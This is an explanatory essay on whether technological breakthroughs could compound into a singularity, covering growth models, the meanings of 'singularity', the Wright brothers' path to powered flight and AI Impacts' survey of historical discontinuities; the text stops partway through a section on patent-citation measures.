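# Technological progress as a series of breakthroughs, and whether it could end in a singularity

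## What do jumps, convergence and singularity mean in models of technology?

A model of technological progress is a rule for how some measure of technology changes over time. The simplest rule raises the measure by a fixed percentage every year. Some models add breakthroughs, or jumps, which are single advances that raise the measure by much more than its usual step. Others add feedback, so that the current level of technology affects how quickly it improves. If the feedback is strong enough, the measure in the model becomes infinite at a definite date. Mathematicians call that date a singularity, and futurists have since used the word for a range of loosely related ideas.

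There is no single standard theory of whether separate breakthroughs could come so fast, and reinforce one another so strongly, that they lead to runaway progress. The relevant ideas come from probability theory, growth economics, the history of technology and, more recently, research on AI systems that help to build AI. Writers in these fields use "convergence" and "singularity" for several different things, so it is easy to mistake evidence of one outcome for evidence of another. For example, progress can come in jumps without speeding up, and it can speed up for ever without reaching infinity on any date.

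### Choosing a measure

Whether an event counts as a jump depends on what you measure. Speed, cost, output per worker and the number of inventions are all measures of technology, but they need not move together. The first atomic bombs show how much they can differ. Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that as late as 1940, no explosive had even twice the strength of TNT. Five years later, the strongest was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

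*Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, a case study from the research group AI Impacts, measures that leap in years of earlier progress. It fits an exponential trend to explosive power per kilogram, from gunpowder onwards, and estimates that the old trend would have taken about seven thousand years to reach the new level. With a straight line instead, the estimate is still more than three thousand years. Discontinuities are usually measured this way, by extrapolating the earlier trend and calculating how many years of progress on it arrived at once.

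The first nuclear bombs showed little if any jump in explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts estimates that making one more bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, compared with roughly $10,500 for a ton of TNT in 1920. Spreading the cost of the whole Manhattan Project over the nine bombs built by then raises the nuclear figure to $111,000 per ton. The comparison is rough because there is no long run of prices to extrapolate from, and the TNT figure leaves out everything in a conventional bomb except the explosive. Still, it makes a jump in cost-effectiveness equal to seven thousand years of earlier progress look very unlikely.

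In an earlier post, *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, AI Impacts guesses that progress gets smoother as the measure gets closer to what people care about. It adds that bombs might be an exception, because one plane can carry a nuclear weapon, while delivering the same power in small bombs takes many planes and crews, which cost far more than the bombs. The jump might come back if the measure is the cost of *delivered* explosive power.

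The choice of measure also affects whether growth looks fast or slow. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, describes a model by the roboticist Hans Moravec in which computer speed is the exponential of "world knowledge". With a constant number of humans doing the research unaided, knowledge grows in a straight line while speed grows exponentially, so one history has two shapes. When computers produce the knowledge instead, both quantities go to infinity on the same date. Taking logarithms flattens an exponential curve into a line, but it cannot remove an infinity. A claim that progress is accelerating is therefore tied to its measure more tightly than a claim that progress diverges. (Even a divergence disappears if one rescales the measure to, say, a percentage of some maximum.)

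### Random steps and arrival rates

Models with jumps use two ideas from probability theory. A random walk is the path of a quantity that moves up or down by chance at every step, as if by coin toss. Most steps cancel out, so the typical distance from the start grows only with the square root of the number of steps, reaching about 10 after 100 steps. A Poisson process describes events that occur at random moments, independently of one another. Its arrival rate is the expected number of events per unit of time.

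A jump-diffusion model combines steady drift, small random fluctuations and occasional jumps. For example, a machine might start with a top speed of 100 km/h. Routine improvement adds 2 km/h a year, and a yearly coin toss adds or subtracts 1 more. Breakthroughs arrive at random, once every five years on average, and each adds 15 km/h. After ten years the expected speed is 100 + 20 + (2 × 15) = 150 km/h. The coin tosses typically shift this by about 3 km/h, but the breakthroughs cause far more variation. The chance of *n* breakthroughs in the decade is e⁻² × 2ⁿ / n!, so there is about a 14% chance of none and about a 14% chance of four or more. The same process can therefore leave the machine near 120 km/h or at about 180 km/h or more.

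So a cluster of four breakthroughs in ten years is weak evidence that progress has sped up. In the example, progress averages 5 km/h a year for ever, and in percentage terms it slows down. Jumps make progress uneven, but it accelerates only if they become more frequent or larger as progress accumulates.

### Two meanings of convergence

In the history of technology, a strand is a line of technical development that can advance separately from others. Strands converge when engineers can combine them to do something that none could do alone. The Wright brothers' aeroplane, which needed wings, controls and a light engine in one machine, is the familiar example. Convergence of this kind does not imply that the next combination will arrive any sooner.

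In mathematics, a series converges when its terms add up to a finite total. If the waits between breakthroughs are 8 years, then 4, 2, 1 and so on, halving each time, they add up to 16 years, so infinitely many breakthroughs fit into 16 years. If the waits are instead 8 years, then 8/2, 8/3, 8/4 and so on, they also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit and there is no final date. Ever-faster breakthroughs therefore lead to a final date only if the waits shrink fast enough for their total to be finite.

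The astronomer Gerald Hawkins proposed a formula for the dates of what he called mindsteps, fundamental shifts in how humans see the world. In the formula, each interval between mindsteps is a quarter of the previous one, so the dates converge on 2053. Sandberg notes that the formula is based on only five data points.

One kind of convergence might cause the other. If every new technology can combine with many existing ones, a growing stock of technologies could shorten the waits between breakthroughs. This is a hypothesis about how invention works, and the use of the word "convergence" for both ideas is not evidence for it.

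### Three meanings of singularity

The word "singularity" entered discussions of technology through an obituary. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Ulam does not make clear which of the two mathematicians chose the phrase. Both would have known it from complex analysis, where a function near an essential singularity comes arbitrarily close to every value instead of simply going to infinity. If they had that meaning in mind, they were describing wild behaviour more than endless growth.

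Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the modern use of the word "singularity". By his own account, reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he first used "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. The next year, in the magazine *Omni*, he compared the coming transition to the centre of a black hole. The Long Now Foundation explains the metaphor by citing Stephen Hawking's remark that the laws of science, and the ability to predict, would break down at such a point. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) accordingly defines the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

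Vinge believed von Neumann was still thinking of normal progress when he spoke of a singularity. For Vinge, the essence of the singularity was the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, without which he expected only a glut of technical riches. He reasoned that once something smarter than humans drives invention, humans cannot foresee what it will create.

By the time of Sandberg's review the word had at least nine meanings, which Sandberg sorted as follows.

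| Label | Meaning | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A | Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster |
| B | Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of better technology |
| C | Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop |
| D | Superintelligence | Minds smarter than human ones appear |
| E | Prediction horizon | The future becomes impossible to predict from present knowledge |
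| F | Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation |
| G | Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes |
| H | Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-curve and passes from acceleration to deceleration |
| I | Infinite progress | The rate of progress reaches infinity in finite time |

Sandberg finds three major groupings among these: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. Meaning H is nearly the opposite of A, since it puts the singularity at the point when acceleration ends. A discussion of runaway breakthroughs should distinguish between infinite progress, the faster part of accelerating change, and the prediction horizon.

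Infinite progress means a finite-time singularity, a date at which a model's measure of technology, or its count of breakthroughs, becomes infinite. Explosive growth is a broader term for growth whose percentage rate keeps rising, with or without a finite end date. Exponential growth is not explosive in this sense because its percentage rate is constant. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones call growth a Type I explosion if its rate rises without bound but stays finite at every moment, and a Type II explosion if output becomes infinite in finite time. Trammell and Korinek use the same terms in *Economic growth under transformative AI*.

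A small calculation shows how much the two differ and how similar they can look. Three measures of technology start at 1 and initially grow by 10% a year. The first measure's percentage growth rate stays constant, the second's rises with the logarithm of its level, and the third's rises in proportion to its level.

| Year | Constant rate | Rate rises with the logarithm of the level | Rate rises with the level |
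|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.65 | 1.91 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 4.30 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 5.43 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.72 | 5.57 | infinite |
| 20 | 7.39 | about 595 | – |
| 30 | 20.1 | about 194 million | – |

The middle case is explosive but has no singularity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that modellers of AI progress have neglected such paths. A common approach makes the speed of progress proportional to some power of the current level, and under that assumption every path faster than an exponential has a vertical asymptote. The assumption therefore rules out explosive growth without a singularity, regardless of the data. Early data would also do little to distinguish the two explosive paths, because they differ by less than 5% at year five, which is within the error of most measures of technology.

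Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to become infinite. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calls a strict mathematical singularity physically impossible but allows that growth could accelerate strongly, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes in a literal infinity. The economists Hakenes and Irmen, whose work Sandberg discusses, rule out models in which knowledge becomes infinite in finite time or starts from zero at a finite date in the past. In their equation for the growth of knowledge, this leaves only exponential growth.

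Sandberg replies that a highly abstract model need not hold for all time. It may fit the present and near future well, then fail when a factor it omits becomes dominant. Singularities in the theory of gravity similarly mark the limits of that theory without discrediting it elsewhere. The reply seems right, partly because models of exponential growth cannot hold for ever either. The volume of space that a civilisation can reach grows only with the cube of time, so its resource use cannot keep growing exponentially. If a model reaches infinity at some date, that date is best read as an upper limit on how long the model can stay true.

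Vinge's sense of "singularity" doesn't depend on either kind of growth. Sandberg sketches a case in which machine intelligence rises in a straight line while human intelligence stays constant. Machines eventually pass the human level, and the breakdown in prediction that Vinge feared could follow without any acceleration. Conversely, a model with a finite-time singularity gives an exact forecast for every moment before the singularity.

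Even careful writers can easily confuse these meanings. Aghion and colleagues say Vinge's 1993 essay seems to predict a Type II explosion, but the essay contains no equation, as Sandberg notes. Vinge describes more intelligent entities arriving on ever shorter time scales. Whether those time scales add up to a finite date, as a Type II explosion requires, depends on how fast they shrink.

### Feedback and self-direction

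Progress is self-directing when the technology itself chooses and carries out the research that improves it. Feedback alone is not enough. In a model by the economist Michael Kremer, a larger population has more people able to advance technology, and better technology supports a larger population. Doubling the population then quadruples the number of people added each year, and Sandberg shows that both population and technology reach infinity at a finite date in this model. But humans still choose all the research, as they do when engineers design new chips on computers that run on older chips.

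In 1965, I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines, which would be self-direction in the full sense. The current term for such loops, recursive self-improvement, is broader. Ord applies it to everything from cases where humans still do almost all the work to cases where AI does all of it. This range suits his purpose because the shape of the growth curve depends on how strong and quick the feedback is, regardless of whether humans or AI do the work. But under this definition, a company can truthfully report recursive self-improvement while its staff set every research goal.

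Self-direction does not guarantee explosive growth either. Ord also counts loops whose gains quickly fade. A system could do all its own research without human involvement, and its progress could still slow each year because each improvement was harder than the last.

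## Was early flight a series of breakthroughs?

The papers of the early aeroplane inventors describe a few breakthroughs and a great deal of patient improvement. The inventors measured what they built and wrote to one another about it, so their progress is easy to check. Popular histories often treat the aeroplane as the model case of separate inventions converging in one breakthrough, but the most famous event, the first powered flight in December 1903, hardly changed any of the quantities that experimenters were then measuring.

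### The strands before 1900

A flying machine needs wings with predictable lift, a light but stiff frame, an engine and propeller with enough thrust, and a way to stay balanced in gusty air. The English baronet George Cayley was studying fixed wings around 1800, and later inventors first learned of his ideas partly through toys. In an 1899 letter to the Smithsonian Institution, reproduced in *Information, Please*, Wilbur Wright recalled that as a boy he built flying "bats" in the style of Cayley and the Frenchman Alphonse Pénaud. He and his brother Orville found that the bats flew worse the larger they were. They later learned that doubling the dimensions multiplied the power needed by eight.

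According to Wright and Wright, in *The Early History of the Airplane*, experimenters had split into two schools by the 1890s. Samuel Langley, who ran the Smithsonian, and the inventor Hiram Maxim concentrated on power, while the German engineer Otto Lilienthal and the Chicago engineer Octave Chanute concentrated on gliding. In 1893 one of the power school's machines, weighing 8,000 pounds (3,600 kg), lifted itself and kept up 30 to 40 miles per hour. It accidentally broke into free flight and crashed because its operators could not balance or steer it.

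Lilienthal contributed the most to the data on wings. He discovered that the air pressure on a curved wing leans forward of the perpendicular, which gives more lift and less drag than a perpendicular force would. Other experimenters relied on his tables of pressure at different angles. He also flew, but only for about five hours in total over five years, before he died in an accident in 1896. Chanute improved a braced double-deck frame that earlier designers had developed, and the Wrights built on it.

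Engine technology advanced largely outside aeronautics. Meyer (2025) notes in *Aeronautics patentees and their strategies, 1880-1918* that experimenters had put steam and internal-combustion engines on model aircraft by 1870. By 1902 the Wrights could write to car makers and ask for a light petrol engine.

The remaining problem was balance. Wilbur Wright thought that the other difficulties were minor and that flying machines would arrive once someone solved balance. He was right about balance, but he wrongly thought that the wing data were good enough.

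### From the first glider to a practical aeroplane

Lilienthal and Chanute balanced their gliders by shifting the pilot's weight. The Wrights objected that a pilot can shift only a limited weight a limited distance, while the disturbing forces grow with wing area and wind speed. Wilbur had watched buzzards recover from gusts by twisting their wing tips, and he proposed twisting a glider's wings in the same way, so that one side met the air at a steeper angle than the other. The wind would then supply the correcting force, which would grow with the disturbance. This is probably the best candidate for a conceptual jump in early flight, because it replaced weight shifting with a method that could scale up.

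The Wrights tested their first full-size glider at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, in 1900. The twisting worked, but the lift was poor. According to Lilienthal's tables, a 21-mile-an-hour wind should have held up the glider and its pilot at an angle of three degrees. It actually took a wind of about 25 miles an hour and an angle near 20 degrees. The brothers got about two minutes of practice in the air, though they had hoped for hours.

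In 1901 the Wright brothers nearly doubled the wing area, to 308 square feet (29 m²), and copied the curvature behind Lilienthal's tables. The lift was still only about a third of the calculated amount. Wilbur blamed several errors. Their wind gauge read nearly 15% too high, the standard coefficient for air pressure was at least 20% too large, and Lilienthal's figure for a three-degree angle was nearly 50% too large. Lift depends on the square of the wind speed, so these three corrections leave 1/1.15² × 1/1.2 × 1/1.5, or about 42% of the calculated lift. The two wings also interfered with each other, which explains some of the remaining gap.

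The 1901 glider had a second fault that could only be found in flight. The wing with the steeper angle sometimes sank when it should have risen, because its extra drag slowed it down. Adding a fixed vertical tail made the machine dangerous. The solution was a movable rear rudder that worked together with the twisting of the wings. Since a front rudder already controlled the up-and-down pitch, the pilot could now control the machine about all three axes.

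The Wrights also gave up on published lift data and built their own test equipment, including a wind tunnel. They measured nearly 50 wing shapes at every 2½ degrees from 0 to 45, around 900 readings in all. In one result that looked absurd, the pressure on a flat square plate was higher at 30 degrees than at 45. To check it, they fixed two plates to a weather vane at 80 degrees to each other. If the reading was right, the vane would swing until one plate stood at about 30 degrees to the wind and the other at about 50, instead of settling with the vane pointing into the wind, and it did.

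With the next glider they made nearly 1,000 flights in September and October 1902, several of them longer than 600 feet (180 m) and some against winds of 36 miles an hour. *The Wrights*, a Library of Congress summary, calls this glider the breakthrough. There is a good case for that, because by then the brothers had reliable data and a reliable way to steer, and the remaining work was mostly engineering.

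The Wrights had expected to borrow a theory of propellers from marine engineers but found only rules of thumb, so they spent months working out a theory themselves. Their first propellers turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than Maxim or Langley had managed. The engine was much less impressive. Most of the makers they wrote to were too busy, so the brothers designed their own, and their mechanic Charles Taylor did the machining. It was running on the test block six weeks after they started the design. It produced 16 horsepower for a few seconds and then settled at 12, which the Wrights later judged to be less than half of what an engine that size should give.

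Good propellers made up for the mediocre engine. Twelve horsepower at 66% efficiency gives about 8 horsepower of useful work. With propellers as inefficient as Langley's, the same thrust would have taken about 16 horsepower, which this engine could not sustain. Langley's engine, by contrast, produced 50 horsepower, according to *Open Source Philosophy and the Dawn of Aviation* (2012), but his aircraft had no roll control and relied on upward-angled wings to right itself. More power would not have given its pilot a way to level the wings. Convergence is therefore a threshold, because a surplus in one strand can make up for a small shortage in another but not for the absence of a strand.

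The Wright brothers spent the last months of 1903 on repairs. Propeller shafts cracked, and sprockets worked loose until the brothers glued them on with tyre cement from their bicycle business. Their first attempt to fly, on 14 December, ended in a stall after 3½ seconds. On 17 December the machine flew four times.

| Flight | Pilot | Time in the air | Distance over the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
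| 1 | Orville | 12 seconds | about 120 feet (37 m) |
| 2 | Wilbur | under 13 seconds | about 195 feet (59 m) |
| 3 | Orville | 15 seconds | just over 200 feet (61 m) |
| 4 | Wilbur | 59 seconds | 852 feet (260 m) |

A gust then rolled the machine over and wrecked it.

On most measures these flights set no record. That same autumn the brothers had stayed up for more than a minute at a time in the 1902 glider, longer than any of the four flights. The first flight's airspeed, about 31 miles an hour, was no higher than that of the 8,000-pound machine ten years earlier. The achievement was that a machine carrying a person had, in a single flight, taken off under its own power, flown forward without losing speed and landed safely. Progress therefore shows a breakthrough in 1903 if it is measured by whether a machine had done all of this, but not if it is measured by time aloft or airspeed.

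The machine was not yet useful either. In 1904 the Wrights invited the Dayton newspapers to watch a new one, which slid off the end of its track without rising. Later that year it flew for several minutes at a time, but it sometimes tipped over in turns whatever the pilot did. The Wrights did not fully fix this until the end of September 1905, after which their flights quickly got longer. A modified version of the 1905 aircraft flew in 1908 to show that it could meet a US government contract, which required it to carry two people and enough fuel for 125 miles at 40 miles an hour.

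The sequence matches four patterns that Korzekwa (2022) reports in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, based on his work at AI Impacts. The first version of a major technology is usually almost useless, improvement is then fast, lesser-known advances come before the famous one, and experts disagree about what will work until someone does it. Korzekwa hasn't tested the patterns statistically, and he thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that at least one of them is mostly wrong. Flight is also one of the technologies he has in mind, so its fit illustrates the patterns more than it independently tests them.

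### How much the inventors shared

The Wrights had help in bringing these strands together. In his first letter to Chanute, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1900), Wright set out his plans in detail and explained why he kept nothing secret. He expected the first flying machine to earn its inventor no money, and he thought the problem too great for one man to solve alone and in secret. Chanute replied within days in *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright* (1900), agreeing about the money and listing earlier experiments similar to the one Wright proposed. Chanute helped others too, including George Spratt, a doctor turned farmer who had written to him in 1898 complaining that he was working in complete isolation. According to the Library of Congress, Chanute later brought Spratt to the Wrights' camp.

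*The Airplane as an Open-Source Invention* (Meyer, 2013) compares this exchange to open-source software. Experimenters copied one another's designs freely and treated the hundreds of aeronautical patents from before 1900 as publications rather than property. *Open Source Philosophy and the Dawn of Aviation* accepts this picture for Europe but describes fierce rivalry in the United States, with Chanute as the main channel for European knowledge. The two accounts can both be true of different years, because the Wrights stopped sharing once they had something to sell. When Langley heard of their 1902 glider and tried to meet them, they politely evaded him. By May 1905 they were offering a practical machine for use in war, as a letter from Chanute (1905) shows.

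Wilbur Wright hoped that open exchange would make the field accelerate. In another letter he told Chanute that Lilienthal's most valuable contribution might prove to be the people he had inspired, since one man can do little but can stir up ten others. If every experimenter recruits ten more over some fixed period, the field grows exponentially. In Meyer's preliminary data, aeronautical patents grew much more slowly than that. Up to 1905 they grew by 5–7% a year in the four countries that granted most of them, doubling only every 10 to 14 years. Patents in all fields grew at about the same rate, so there is no sign that recruitment was making aeronautics grow faster than invention in general.

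The direction of the work did change. Before 1900 more than half of the patents were for balloons and other lighter-than-air craft, and fixed-wing designs rose from under 20% of patents in the 1880s to over half after 1908. Meyer finds that the sharpest part of the shift came in 1903–05, before most people knew of the Wrights' success. According to Chanute, German and French experimenters still doubted that success in May 1905. Many inventors were evidently already moving towards fixed-wing machines, which suggests that the breakthrough would not have been long delayed without the Wrights. This is not proof, because a patent for a fixed-wing machine need not include a working method of control.

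### Flight records after 1903

Airspeed records rose steadily for half a century, then surged. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* covers official records from 1903 to 1976 and finds one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. The Fairey Delta 2, a British research jet, made that jump in 1956, when it raised the record by 19 years' worth of progress. The record had risen by an average of 16 miles an hour each year before then, and it rose by an average of 129 miles an hour each year from then until 1965.

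In percentage terms, growth in the speed record was slowing both before and after the burst, so it was not explosive. A steady gain of 16 miles an hour each year adds up to about 800 over five decades, so annual growth had fallen to about 2% by the mid-1950s. The burst raised it above 10%, but by 1965 the record was above 2,000 miles an hour, and the burst's yearly gain amounted to only about 6%. According to Wikipedia, the record for crewed, air-breathing jets is still the one set in 1976 by the SR-71, an American spy plane. If the burst had lasted another 60 years, it would have added more than 7,700 miles an hour.

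Crossing the Atlantic gives a longer series, because ships supply the earlier trend. AI Impacts finds these discontinuities for passenger aircraft or aircraft that could have carried a passenger:

| Year | Aircraft | Speed in knots | Years of earlier progress at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1919 | Modified Vickers Vimy bomber | 106 | 351 |
| 1938 | Focke-Wulf Condor | 174 | 19 |
| 1945 | Lockheed Constellation | 288 | 25 |
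| 1973 | Concorde | 1,035 | 19 |
| 1974 | SR-71 | 1,569 | 21 |

The Vimy's enormous figure mostly reflects how slowly ships had improved. It flew less than 90 knots faster than the record-setting steamship *Oregon* of 1884, while Concorde gained several hundred knots on earlier airliners and counts for only 19 years. The dates are more telling. The aeroplane's largest measured discontinuity came 16 years after Kitty Hawk, when a war had already paid for big, reliable bombers. (AI Impacts has not verified its data, and found no records for the 15 years before Concorde, though it argues that Concorde would probably count as a discontinuity anyway.)

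Aeroplanes produced no discontinuity in altitude. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) lists six since 1783, which came from two balloons, a German long-range gun, two V-2 rockets and some pellets launched in 1957.

Commercial aircraft improved mainly by getting bigger. In *Scaling Trajectories in Civil Aircraft (1913-1997)*, Frenken and Leydesdorff (2000) described 143 designs by their engine power, wingspan, length, take-off weight, speed and range. They divided each of these by each of the others, then rescaled the resulting 30 ratios into shares that add up to 1. They measured how far a new design, with shares *q*, departs from an older one, with shares *p*, as the sum of *q* × log₂(*q*/*p*). The sum is zero if the new aircraft keeps all the old proportions.

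By this measure, the Douglas DC-3 of 1936 and the later Boeing 707 each started a line of scaled versions at their own firms, and the rest of the industry followed only after further redesigns. Between the DC-3 and the DC-7 of 1956, speed doubled and range and take-off weight each rose fivefold, with no change in the basic technology. Over those twenty years, speed grew by about 3.5% a year, and range and weight by about 8.4%.

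A weakness of the measure is that its ratios mix units, so recording weight in tonnes instead of kilograms would change the results. For the DC-3, the ratios of weight to wingspan and weight to length make up almost three-quarters of the total, so the measure mostly tracks how heavy an aircraft is for its size.

Scaling eventually met a physical limit, because propellers lose efficiency quickly as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound. Frenken and Leydesdorff describe how engineers foresaw this and turned to jets and other engines. These new engines restarted progress, but no comparable change followed for airliners. Concorde once flew from New York to London in under 2 hours 53 minutes. AirlineRatings' *British Airways 747 sets New York-London subsonic record* reports that a subsonic airliner, helped by a storm, set a record for its class of 4 hours 56 minutes years later.

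### Did aircraft speed up the invention of aircraft?

Atlantic crossing speeds are the best evidence that flight was part of an accelerating series. Korzekwa estimates that the average speed of sailing ships on the route doubled in roughly 300 years. Steamships then doubled the speed in about 50 years, and aircraft doubled it twice in less than 40. Someone who extended that pattern in 1974 would have expected another doubling within 20 years at most. The speed has not doubled in the half century since, and scheduled passengers now cross more slowly than they could on Concorde.

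Flying also helped designers directly. The Wrights discovered the sinking wing only by gliding, and the fault in turns only by flying in circles under power. They fitted the 1903 machine with a stopwatch, an anemometer and a revolution counter to check their propeller calculations. Better machines allowed more flying, which exposed more faults. Lilienthal had flown for five hours in five years, while the Wrights made nearly 1,000 flights in two months. Aircraft therefore helped to improve later aircraft, but only by supplying experience. People still had to notice each fault, think of a cure and build it. The wind-tunnel work did not depend on a working aeroplane.

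Success also attracted more inventors. According to Meyer, annual patent applications in aeronautics more than quadrupled between 1907 and 1910, a rate of about 60% a year, after public flights had convinced people that the machines worked. The first increase, in 1906, came mainly from inventors already in the field, and many newcomers joined them over the next four years. Most of the newcomers seem to have left soon afterwards, often after a single patent. Meyer suggests several reasons for the later fall in applications, including duplicate ideas, the growing need for training and equipment, and the industry's low earnings. Enthusiasm can quickly start a feedback loop in which success attracts more inventors, but the loop stops when the newcomers have nothing useful to add.

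Companies owned about 10% of aeronautical patents by 1914 and about a quarter during the First World War, when military sales paid for professional research. Patent counts are a poor guide to wartime progress. They fell even though research spending rose sharply, because inventors did not want the enemy to read their designs. Military spending also helped aviation in peacetime, and the first airlines flew converted bombers. But governments bought aircraft because they were at war, not simply because aircraft had improved.

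The waits between new aircraft models grew longer, when they should have become shorter if progress in aircraft had sped up further progress. Frenken and Leydesdorff put the average wait at 5.6 years for the Douglas line that began with the DC-3 and 6.2 years for Boeing from the 707 to the 777, and they note that waits were usually much shorter before the Second World War. Later airliners were far larger and more complex, so each new model may have been a bigger step. But the industry also had more money, more engineers and far more experience than the Wrights.

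## How often does technology jump ahead of its trend?

Official airspeed records contain one jump of more than ten years in seven decades. Flight alone can't show whether that rate is high or low for technology. AI Impacts wanted a base rate for AI, so it looked at how common jumps were in 38 trends across 21 areas, from pyramid heights to chess programs. If large jumps are rare in technology generally, anyone who predicts one in AI needs a specific reason to expect it.

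### Measuring a jump in years

The researchers collected candidates from their own knowledge, from online searches and from members of the public, whom they offered a bounty. For each candidate they chose measures with usable historical data. For Eli Whitney's cotton gin, for example, they used the pounds of cotton that one person could gin in a day. They then decided whether the earlier trend looked linear or exponential and measured each new point in years of earlier progress, as they did for explosives.

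In their worked example, a measure stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later it reaches 800. At the old rate, that gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years, so it came 95 years early. For an exponential trend, the same calculation uses the logarithms of the values.

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it delivers 10 to 100 years of progress, large if it delivers at least 100, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point fell well outside any plausible continuation. Robustness is a subjective judgement, but it is hard to do without, because some series are sparse. The one for European book production has a point only every 50 or 100 years, and if such a series is even slightly noisy, a point will sometimes fall a century away from the best-guess line by chance.

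A slow earlier trend can inflate a jump measured in years, as it did for the first non-stop Atlantic flight. The same happened with superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. The first one, mercury, discovered in 1911, worked only below 4.2 kelvin. The record temperature then rose by about 0.41 kelvin a year, and physicists understood the standard theory of 1957 to rule out anything above roughly 30 kelvin. In 1986 a ceramic reached about that limit. The next year a related ceramic, YBa₂Cu₃O₇, worked above 90 kelvin, which AI Impacts counts as a jump of 140 years, or about 57 kelvin at the old rate. After the jump the record rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, at which rate the same 57 kelvin would have taken ten years.

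### The ten clearest cases

AI Impacts found 88 discontinuities equal to ten or more years of progress, 39 of them large. Only 20 of the 88 were robust, and 14 of those were also large. One event can make several measures jump at once, so the 88 discontinuities came from 63 events. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) counts ten events that caused large robust jumps, five that caused moderate robust jumps, and 48 doubtful cases in which the earlier trend was too unclear to make the departure remarkable.

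| Year | Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| 1858 | The steamship *Great Eastern* | Ship size | about 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
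| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Length of bridge span | over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| 1987 | YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | Superconducting temperature | 140 |

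Several of these jumps depend heavily on the choice of measure. The 1858 cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for a message of more than about 1,400 words. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years early against an exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years early against the accelerating curve that warship sizes had been following. The estimates also change as the data improve. An early post, *The Biggest Technological Leaps* (Grace, 2015), put the nuclear jump at about 6,000 years and the superconductor jump at about 150. Grace expects further small corrections but would be surprised if the list of ten gained or lost more than three entries.

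The cases had different causes. Nuclear weapons drew on a newly discovered source of energy, had a budget of about $23 billion in 2018 money, and needed a critical mass of material to work. The Paris Gun may have been feasible for years before anyone wanted one, since it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. The missile had to be a jump because an unpowered projectile needs a speed of about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. Rockets could improve smoothly for decades, and the first to cross would still be far faster than any aeroplane. Grace points out that someone following both trends could have predicted this.

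Many famous inventions produced no large jump. AI Impacts found that penicillin caused no discontinuity in syphilis deaths, and it found no discontinuity in the energy of particle accelerators. It estimated that Whitney's cotton gin was 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend, but the data were poor. The two AI trends in the study were also smooth. AlexNet, the 2012 program that popularized neural networks for recognizing images, was only a few years ahead of the trend in its yearly competition, and the largest deviation in computer chess ratings was about four years.

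### A loose upper bound

Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) had at least one large robust jump. AI Impacts regards this as a loose upper bound on how common such trends are, because it looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. The share among ordinary trends could be far lower. On the other hand, the researchers may have missed some jumps because they followed some trends for only part of their history. The frequency of jumps in technology has no exact value, because there is no natural list of all trends to sample from and anyone can keep narrowing a measure until some product jumps ahead on it.

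Even in this favourable sample, large robust jumps accounted for an average of only 14% of a trend's total progress and occurred about once per thousand years of its history. Jumps were much more common in measures that few people cared about for their own sake. The 16 trends in single features of products, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7.

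Most of the discontinuities date from after 1800, which partly reflects better records. Since then they have not obviously become more frequent. The gaps between the large robust discontinuities from 1858 onwards were 0, 8, 52, 1, 12, 14, 12 and 30 years, and the study found none between 1987 and its publication in 2020. Ten events from a hand-picked set of trends can't establish whether discontinuities are becoming more frequent in general, but these gaps show no pattern of shrinking.

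Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. If the relationship is real, a jump is a sign that more fast progress will follow. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking, and it could have two explanations. The new technology might have more room for improvement than the old one. Or it might already have been improving faster before it overtook the old one, so the record starts improving at that faster rate when the new technology takes over.

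### Looking for jumps in patents

Performance records can miss a breakthrough in knowledge. Park and Magee (2016), in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling*, looked for such breakthroughs in patent citations. Each patent cites earlier ones, so the citations form a network through which knowledge passes down. A patent's persistence, *P*, measures how much of its knowledge survives in later patents. The main paths are the lines of descent that run through the most persistent patents. Park and Magee's best measure scores each patent as

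*P* × paths / (1 + citations + paths),

where "paths" is the number of main paths that meet at the patent and "citations" is the number of earlier patents in the same field that it cites. If two main paths meet at a patent that cites three predecessors, its score is a third of its persistence.

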